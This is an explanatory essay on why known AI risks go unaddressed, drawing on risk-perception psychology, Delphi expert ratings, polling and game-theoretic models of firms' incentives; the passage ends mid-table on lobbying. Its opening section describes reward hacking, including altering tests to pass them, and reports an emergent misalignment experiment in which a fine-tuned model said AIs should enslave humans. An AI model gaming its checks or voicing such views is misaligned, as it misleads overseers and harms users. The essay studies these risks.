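# Why visible and probable AI risks go unaddressed

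## What it means to leave a known risk unaddressed

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) occur after years of public warning. Researchers, journalists and officials discuss the danger, but the harm still happens, often many times, before any law or enforceable rule takes effect. Such failures predate AI, and psychologists, management scholars and policy writers have studied them in terrorism, financial crises and climate change. Their work offers terms for describing these failures and possible explanations for why they happen.

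Not every AI failure is a known risk left unaddressed, but reward hacking is. It means scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded, without doing what was intended, as when a program passes its tests by altering them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) described the problem. Ten years later, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) still listed it among the standard worries about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

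The same article describes an unexpected failure. The team took OpenAI's GPT-4o model and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. Some asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and some praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, while none of the original model's were. The team named the effect emergent misalignment and reported that it had surprised even researchers in the field.

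Emergent misalignment has so far been shown only in the laboratory, and there is no record of it injuring anyone. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict harm in practice, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and changes with minor features of the training data, such as the length of the responses. Still, nobody can fault a regulator for having no rule against emergent misalignment in 2024, before the finding was published, whereas ignorance has not been an explanation for leaving reward hacking unaddressed since 2016.

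### Gray rhinos, black swans and predictable surprises

The best-known name for the unexpected kind of event is "black swan", from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In his *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines it as an event that lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, has an extreme impact, and leads people to invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable.

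Michele Wucker, an American policy strategist, coined the term "gray rhino" as the opposite of "black swan." A gray rhino is a highly probable, high-impact threat that is visible but still neglected. In an interview with Jaye (2017), *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, she distinguished it from the elephant in the room, which nobody mentions. People discuss a gray rhino but do nothing about it.

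Wucker set out five stages of response in a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?* In *denial*, people reject the problem, which softens the shock and delays the response. In *muddling*, they accept that the problem exists but find reasons not to deal with it promptly. In *diagnosis*, they accept the need to act and look for causes and remedies. *Panic* comes when the crisis is at hand, and the urgency makes action possible but good judgement less likely. The last stage, *action*, sometimes comes only after the damage is done.

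Real cases do not pass through these stages in order, and Wucker does not claim that they do. She placed the migration crisis of 2016 in muddling, diagnosis and panic at once, and climate change in all five stages. This flexibility makes the scheme much less useful for prediction. If a threat is in the muddling stage, people have acknowledged it but not acted, and the label does not explain why they haven't. Wucker told Jaye that she offers a framework for asking the right questions, not a ready-made plan for solving the problem.

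The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins come closer to explaining the causes. They use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches an organisation off guard even though the organisation had the information to anticipate it. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) sorts the causes of such surprises into three groups.

- **Cognitive.** People are too optimistic, judge blame in their own favour, discount the future heavily, prefer inaction to any step that causes a small harm, and neglect dangers they have not met in vivid form.
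- **Organisational.** Each agency or department holds part of the information and none has the job of preventing the disaster. Leaders also earn little credit for averting something the public never saw coming.
- **Political.** Small groups with a strong interest in an issue outweigh a large public with a weak one. They can fund politicians, call for further study, or spread doubt, as the tobacco industry did about smoking.

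Bazerman warns against picking only one of these causes. He argues that people like single explanations, and that a remedy aimed at one cause leaves the others in place. He also divides prevention into recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising resources against it, any one of which can fail. On his account, the United States government under Bill Clinton recognised the threat of aviation terrorism but did not give it priority, while the administration of George W. Bush failed to recognise it. This division is more useful than the stages because the analyst has to say where the response failed.

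The labels can overlap. Taleb calls the attacks of September 11, 2001 a black swan because, he argues, if the risk had been reasonably conceivable the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened. Bazerman calls them a predictable surprise. Hijackers had tried in 1994 to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1995 the American government learned of a plot to hijack eleven airliners and to crash a light plane full of explosives into the headquarters of the CIA. He grants that nobody knew four airliners would strike New York and Washington. The two disagree less than it seems, because Taleb is describing the particular attack and Bazerman the weakness it exploited. Similarly, Wucker treats the financial crisis of 2008 as a black swan produced by several gray rhinos colliding.

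The choice of label, then, depends heavily on how narrowly one describes the event. In 2017 Wucker classed AI as an "unidentified" rhino, one whose nature was still unclear. That was fair for the technology as a whole, but it would be a poor description of a particular harm that someone had already described in print.

None of the labels explains why one warning led to action and another did not. Bazerman's three groups are so broad that almost any failure fits at least one. Analysts also tend to apply the labels after the event, when hindsight bias makes old warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

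### Three tests: known, probable, unaddressed

Stricter criteria reduce that problem but do not remove it. A harm counts as *known* if someone published a dated warning describing it before the first documented case. The warning must be public because it is hard to establish what people had in mind, sometimes even for the people themselves. In *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette about serving as an expert witness against the tobacco industry, when government lawyers pressed him to weaken his written testimony. The request unsettled him, but he did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another witness had faced the same pressure, and only then did he realize that it might have been witness tampering. Asked whether he had failed to notice or had noticed and failed to act, he said it was somewhere in between.

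A test that relies on published warnings will miss some blameworthy failures. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) separates harms that nobody could have foreseen from "willfully unforeseen" harms, where a proper analysis would have found the problem but the developers had reasons not to do one. The test leaves out willfully unforeseen harms that nobody published a warning about. This is a real loss, but including them would mean guessing what somebody ought to have known. The test counts a warning no matter who published it because, according to the same paper, affected communities often easily see harms that the people building the technology do not.

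A harm is *probable* if recorded cases show that it happens often, or if experts judged it likely. It is *unaddressed* if there is no binding measure against it, or if there is one but it has not reduced the harm. A binding measure is a law, regulation, court order or other enforceable rule, not a company's pledge or a voluntary guideline. The *delay* is the time from the first documented public warning to the date the first binding measure took effect.

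The part of the last test about reducing harm is the hardest to apply. Total cases can rise while the rate per user falls, because more people use the product, and legislators seldom arrange for anyone to count cases before a law takes effect. Delay is easier to measure, but it can make a government look better than it should, because a law counts as ending the delay even if nobody enforces it. Delay also differs between jurisdictions, since a law in one country does not help a victim in another.

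### Rare for each user, near certain for society

The word "probable" hides a trap, because the same harm can be very unlikely for each person and practically certain for a population. Suppose that a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a given user a dangerous answer on a given day. Someone who uses it every day for a year has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of ever meeting the failure. If 100 million people use it daily, the expected number of cases is

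100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 a day,

or about 36,500 a year.

The chance of at least one case on a given day is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the daily chance for each user and *n* is the number of users. If *p* is one in a million, a case is as likely as not on any given day with about 693,000 users. With 100 million users, the chance of a day without one is negligible. The formula assumes that failures strike users independently, which is often false for software. A faulty update can cause no failures for weeks and then thousands in an afternoon. Dependence between failures changes how much the daily count varies, but the average for 100 million users is still 100 a day.

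Testing before release will usually miss a failure this rare. If the chance is one in a million per conversation, a developer who examines 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures, and would need to examine about three million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. So a user who says it has never happened to them, a tester who found nothing and a hospital that sees the victims may all be reporting accurately. How much the failure matters also depends on the kind of harm, since a hundred spoiled recipes a day are a nuisance but a hundred deaths a day would be a public emergency.

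### The 2026 Delphi study

Many AI risks lack case counts, and the usual substitute is expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to collect that judgement systematically. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

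The panel considered 24 categories of risk. Members rated severity only in fields where they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people judged each category. For each category, a member divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Members did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

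These five categories ranked highest if nothing changed:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
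| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order within the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The breadth of concern is more striking, as the panel gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Precautions lowered every estimate, but five categories stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

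The panel fairly clearly assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable and among the least responsible. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same split between responsibility and vulnerability, but address it through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. They find that these mechanisms are new or missing for AI. Much of the harm is therefore an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who make the decisions.

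The percentages are rough. They average the personal beliefs of a panel of AI risk specialists, some of whom nominated themselves. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The severity scale is also rough. It puts a million deaths and an authoritarian takeover at the same level, and it doesn't cover losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

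The categories are too coarse to show the risk of some particular harms. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, groups humiliating or sexual imagery with fraud, scams and blackmail, so the panel produced no separate estimate for sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent). The rankings also depended on the wording of the question. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th of 24 categories by severity, but eighth when all the experts, whatever their field, named their three greatest concerns.

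The study can thus help with the test of probability, at least for broad classes of harm. It cannot show that anyone knew of a harm before 2025, because the panel had not yet met. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which precautions would work. Their single rating for responsibility combines who can act, who ought to act and who contributes to the harm, though these are different people in several of the cases below.

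### The choice of cases

Explaining why some responses are slow requires comparing them with faster ones, and the main example of a faster response here is driverless cars. If every neglected harm involved an industry that lobbied against regulation, lobbying would look like the cause. But if industries had lobbied just as much over the harms that regulators dealt with quickly, lobbying would not explain the difference.

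The cases also differ in who could act and who bears the harm. Toolmakers, online platforms and legislators can all intervene against sexual deepfakes, which harm the people depicted. A police department decides how far to trust a face recognition match, and the person wrongly arrested suffers for its mistake. A chatbot's developer controls how much it flatters, while the harm falls on users in distress. In other cases, the people who could act bear at least some of the harm themselves. Lawyers are responsible for checking the citations they file, and a judge may punish them if any are invented. Developers of AI agents that cheat on their tasks suffer some of the damage because they use such agents themselves.

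Differences in who bears the harm allow a rough check on explanations based on incentives. If incentives cause most of the delay, decision-makers should respond faster and more effectively to harms that affect them than to harms that affect strangers. A handful of cases is too few to measure how much each cause contributes, but one clear exception is enough to refute a claim that some factor always causes delay.

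The selection is biased because it includes only dangers that proved real, and choosing differently among these cases would not fix that. It leaves out warnings that came to nothing. Officials who ignored those warnings were right to do so, but they may have had no better evidence at the time than the officials who turned out to be wrong.

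## How people judge dangers they already know about

The response to a danger may be slow because people hear the warning and do not feel alarmed. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge known dangers, mostly by asking about hazards such as nuclear power, vaccines and climate change. Their results partly explain why particular AI harms cause little alarm. They explain less about attitudes to AI in general, since most Americans already tell pollsters that it is developing too fast.

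### Dread, unfamiliarity and expected deaths

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study as closely as they could and set out the procedure. Some participants judged only the benefits of each item and others only its risks. Those judging risks thought about the chance of dying and put the 30 items in order. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored at 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the lowest. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if they thought it too high, how many times safer the item would have to become.

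Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it inspires dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the 1978 team could represent all nine scales with two dimensions. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening on a gut level. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that seem new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

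Slovic and his colleagues also tested whether people judge risk by expected deaths. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked a group of experts and three groups of lay people to rate the same list, then compared the scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores matched the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores matched them only moderately. For two of the lay groups, the team could predict the scores almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and people's own guesses at the number of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine scales was related to the experts' scores.

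The gap between lay and expert rankings was widest for nuclear power, which League members and students ranked as the riskiest item on the list and experts ranked much lower. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against one that size in the coming year were about two million to one. Lay people probably overestimated the size of a disaster, but they were not wrong to consider one. The death count for an average year leaves out rare catastrophes and doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to take the risk.

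Dread seems to affect how risky people judge something to be more than unfamiliarity does. The 75 Americans whom Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited online in 2013 rated food colouring among the three newest items on a list, and thought the people exposed to it knew less about its risks than those exposed to any other item. Yet they gave it a risk score of 17, the joint lowest. Nuclear power, which they rated about as new but dreaded more than any other item, scored 64.

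The general pattern has lasted. Risk rankings from 1978 and 2013 correlated at 0.83, and dread had more influence by 2013. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested 382 people with an updated list that included global warming and fake news. The two dimensions fitted average ratings well but individuals' ratings only modestly, so they describe differences between hazards better than they describe how any one person thinks.

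*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) treats AI as a typical example of a new hazard that people feel unable to control. On this theory, AI as a whole should cause some alarm, but a wrongful arrest or an invented legal citation should cause much less, because it harms one person at a time, is seldom fatal and comes from what looks like ordinary office software. This is an inference, since none of these rating studies covered such harms.

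People can also rate a risk as high and not want anyone to reduce it. In 1978, participants tended to want larger risk reductions for items they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.75 among those who had first judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had first judged risks. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to be statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, at 77, but on average participants wanted almost no change in their risk. Participants who had judged risks gave motor vehicles a score of 50 but wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. With 75 participants, the study cannot show why the correlation weakened, but it is a reason not to assume that the public will demand rules for a technology it considers dangerous.

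### Decisions from experience

Most people judge a chatbot by using it rather than by reading its error rate. Psychologists call a choice based on outcomes a person has experienced, rather than on stated probabilities, a *decision from experience*. People can make very different choices when faced with the same odds, depending on whether they learn them through experience or from stated probabilities.

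For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the amounts and probabilities on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from the option behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people answered each problem in each condition. The table shows how many chose the option with the higher expected value, which is the amount multiplied by its probability.

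| Option with higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
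| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant in every problem except the second. Students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, while those who had read the odds chose as if it mattered more.

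The third problem is the most like a decision about safety, because it is a choice between a small certain loss and a small chance of a large one. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Among those who sampled, all 12 who happened to see the large loss less often than its odds predicted chose the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

Hertwig and colleagues found two causes. Students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws for each problem, or about seven from each button. People who draw so few times usually see a rare outcome less often than its true rate, or never, as 78% of the students did. Students also gave more weight to recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare outcome. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

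Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people underweight rare events in decisions from experience because of sampling error, meaning that they respond sensibly to samples that happen to be unrepresentative. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. The dispute matters less for AI than for theories of choice, because sampling error alone could leave most users unconcerned about a serious fault.

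Suppose that a program makes a serious mistake in 1% of uses. The chance of getting through 50 uses without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

Of 1,000 people who each use the program 50 times, about 605 never see the fault, 306 see it once and 89 see it more than once. Together they get about 500 serious mistakes. A user needs 69 uses to have an even chance of seeing the fault and 299 to have a 95% chance. So most users can miss even a failure that is far more common than the one-in-a-million dangerous answer considered earlier.

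The calculation also assumes that people notice every mistake. If they notice only one in five, the chance of seeing none in 50 uses rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. For example, a lawyer who never looks up the cases a chatbot cites may count invented ones as correct.

### Why slow, statistical dangers fail to alarm

Elke Weber, a psychologist who worked on both the Haifa experiment and the 2013 rating study, has applied this research to climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argues that people take precautions when they feel worried. Repeated personal experience of harm worries people more effectively than an expert's statistical summary, which takes effort to think through and seldom frightens anyone. When feeling and analysis conflict, people usually follow the feeling. People with phobias avoid things even though they know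 the avoidance does no good, and people who accept that climate change is serious may still feel no urge to act.

People neglect some known dangers partly because they are far in the future. Weber draws on work by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who proposed that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. Abstract events provoke little emotion. Precautions against climate change require people to give up something concrete now to avoid something abstract later. People also discount delayed outcomes steeply compared with immediate ones, though Weber considers this mostly a restatement of the problem. The name of a danger can also change how people react to it. Reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used a scientific name for it.

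A printed probability may affect people most when they have nothing else to go on. That would reconcile Weber's account with the Haifa results, in which students who read the odds gave rare events too much weight. Weber gives a similar example. Parents who read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine sometimes refuse it, while doctors who have seen thousands of uneventful vaccinations recommend it. In another experiment, people knew that they could accept a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results they favoured the gamble. A warning about AI could likewise lose its effect on people who use AI every day without incident.

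Concern based on experience is also unstable. Weber points out that people give a rare event less attention than it deserves on average, but more than it deserves just after it happens, because recent events strongly influence their judgment. A government that relied on experience would do too little for years and might then do too much after a shocking case.

Her account does not fit every AI harm. A sexual deepfake is immediate and concrete for the person in it. The danger is abstract only to people who have not yet been affected, but they include most of the officials and executives who could reduce it.

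Many people also believe they are safer than others, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein called unrealistic optimism. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, reports that most people consider themselves better than average drivers, safer than most with power tools and less likely to have a heart attack. Some of them may be right. If a few reckless drivers cause most crashes, most drivers have fewer crashes than the mean, although most cannot be safer than the median driver. According to the article, people accept greater risks from activities they feel they control, such as skiing, than from things they do not control, such as airlines or food additives. People who write their own prompts and read the answers may feel a similar control over a chatbot, but the article's evidence covers everyday hazards, not software.

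### Does one worry crowd out another?

Weber also proposed the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that concern about one danger reduces concern about others. It could explain why a known AI harm gets little response during a war or a recession, or when a more dramatic AI risk is in the news. In early support of the hypothesis, some researchers found that economic worries displaced concern about climate change during the 2008 recession.

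The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a stronger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country had been in lockdown for three months. If people had a limited capacity for worry, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply. Three of the four measures of how serious respondents thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for their own families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Climate change was chosen as the bigger threat to the future of the world by 55% of respondents, and COVID-19 by 33%.

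Attention to climate change did fall. The team searched about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after. Yet people judged climate change to be about as serious as before. This suggests that people can talk much less about a danger and still believe in it.

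The study does not refute the hypothesis. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys and may have offset the pandemic's effect, and the questions were more about beliefs than worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Worry may also spread from one danger to another. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to worry about other kinds too.

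Critics of AI companies often make a similar claim, that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from harms it already causes, such as bias and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a well-known version from the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI already posed risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about present harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants in the first and third experiments rated what AI was capable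 of causing. Those in the second and third rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table compares the ratings of participants who read about existential risks with those of the control group.

| Rating | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
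| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms is the only result that supports the critics. It was not quite statistically significant after the correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

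Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about present harms. But the experiments measured the effect of five headlines on paid survey participants, not the effect of years of news coverage, and they did not include officials or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether the existential debate affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible in institutions, because a committee that spends a week on one bill cannot spend the same week on another. The critics may therefore be right that the debate distracts governments, even though it does not seem to distract the public.

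### How concerned people are about AI

Public concern about AI is high, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast.

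About eight in ten respondents said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation. Respondents gave losing control of AI about as much importance as the threat to jobs, even though it is the kind of distant, abstract danger that, on Weber's account, should fail to alarm people. The poll did not measure emotion, so they may have been stating a considered opinion without feeling much fear.

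People's optimism about their own exposure to AI risks has limits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. The article also reports that data centres had become prominent in major political races before the midterm elections. Data centres are large buildings in particular places, so they are much easier to picture than an error rate.

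Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the warnings apply to them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Their argument supports Weber's view that concrete dangers move people more, and suggests that public concern about AI could grow if campaigners chose different examples.

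Polls like AP-NORC's are weak evidence of how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. Respondents rated the importance of several AI policy goals, and they could call all of them very important without giving anything up. Someone can sincerely want AI kept under human control and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025) ranks risks using a survey of people from several stakeholder groups, not a sample of voters. Misinformation and disinformation came first among risks for 2027, while concern about "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was low. According to the report, AI tools are making false information more plentiful and harder to recognise. Respondents may therefore have ranked an AI-related harm first, as misinformation, while putting AI itself near the bottom. A government that looked only at the low ranking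 for AI would underestimate the demand for action.

Lack of worry therefore cannot fully explain why AI harms go unaddressed. Weber writes that worry may be necessary for protective action but is not sufficient. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, so neither party had an obvious lead to defend or a large disadvantage to overcome. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI. Politicians also have reason to doubt that voters would give them credit for preventing a harm, since research on disaster spending has found that voters reward relief more than preparation.

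## Why those who could act often gain little by acting

Even people who take a danger seriously can lose money or votes by preventing it. The Delphi panel's ratings of responsibility and vulnerability suggest that much of the harm from AI falls on people other than those who cause it. For example, an app store can earn a commission on each sale by an app that makes sexual deepfakes, while the person in the picture bears the harm.

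### The share of the harm a firm bears

Suppose that a precaution costs a firm $10 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 50% to 10%. The expected harm falls from $50 million to $10 million, so society avoids $40 million of harm for $10 million. If the firm bears only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, the precaution saves it 40*s* million dollars. It comes out ahead only if

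40*s* > 10, or *s* > 0.25.

If a firm could spend $10 million to prevent $40 million in harm but would bear only a tenth of that harm itself, it would save only $4 million. Its managers could completely believe a warning about the harm and still have no financial reason to act on it.

Liability raises the firm's share, but often not by enough. If victims win full compensation in one case out of five and the firm loses nothing else, *s* is 0.2 and the firm still skips the precaution. Courts would have to award winning victims more than 1.25 times the damage to change the firm's decision, and five times the damage to make it bear the whole expected harm. Even then, a small firm with $20 million in assets would skip the precaution, because it cannot lose more than its assets and the precaution saves it at most 40% of them, or $8 million.

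A firm that underestimates the risk will act only if it bears an even larger share of the harm. If it thinks the chance of harm is 20% without the precaution and 4% with it, it expects to prevent only $16 million of harm and will act only if it bears more than 62.5% of it.

The example assumes that managers care only about profit and that every harm has a price. Some managers take precautions out of conscience, and it is hard to say what a wrongful arrest costs in dollars.

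### When a rival can skip the precaution

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar products, and each product could cause its own $100 million harm with the probabilities above. A harm from either product costs each firm $15 million, because customers lose trust in the whole industry. The precaution also delays a launch, so a firm that takes it alone loses $5 million in profit to its rival. Both firms know these figures, and they decide once, at the same time, whether to take the precaution.

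If only A takes the precaution, it pays $10 million, saves $6 million (40% of $15 million) and loses $5 million in business to B, leaving it $9 million worse off. B pays nothing, saves $6 million and gains the $5 million in business. If both take it, each pays $10 million and saves $12 million, $6 million from each firm's precaution. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, compared with neither firm acting.

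| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A +2, B +2 | A −9, B +11 |
| **A skips it** | A +11, B −9 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B are each $9 million better off skipping the precaution, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it, although each would prefer that both took it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Competition has also raised the share of the harm from its own product that a firm must bear for the precaution to be worthwhile, from 25% to 37.5%.

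A common rule would solve the problem if the expected penalty for skipping the precaution were more than $9 million. If inspectors caught one offender in three, the fine would have to exceed $27 million. Customers could also solve it if they could tell which product was safer. If the $5 million in business went to the more careful firm instead, a firm acting alone would gain $1 million. A firm that skipped the precaution while its rival took it would gain $1 million, rather than the $2 million it would have gained by taking it too, so both would act. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly may also cooperate without a rule, though this gets harder when there are many of them or they cannot check what the others are doing.

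Whether the firms would want a rule depends on how much a harm costs them. In the table, each gains $2 million if a rule binds both. If a harm from either product cost each firm less than $12.5 million, both would prefer that neither took the precaution, even though society would still gain if they did.

AI executives also disagree about a common rule. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry self-regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want a new government agency, object that FINRA works only because it enforces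 laws passed by Congress and a federal agency supervises it. The payoff table supports their objection, since a self-regulator that could not impose penalties would leave each firm with the same $9 million incentive to skip the precaution.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The public may fail to demand a rule that would benefit it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act in their shared interest because everyone benefits from a success whether or not they helped, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make it worth paying for the whole campaign alone.

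Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The rule would be worth $2 billion to the public and cost the companies $1 billion. Each company could reasonably spend millions to defeat it. Nobody would spend more than $20 to support it, and most people would spend nothing, because one letter to a senator is very unlikely to change the result. Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by making people contribute or by offering benefits only to members, such as the insurance a trade union provides.

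His argument predicts who will organise and pay. It does not predict that the better-organised side will always win.

### Lobbying and campaign money, 2025–2026

AI companies have rapidly increased their lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, reviews the federal disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's spending, and *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, from the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, reports figures from the *Financial Times*.

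| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | about $7.5 million | up 61% in a year | POGO |
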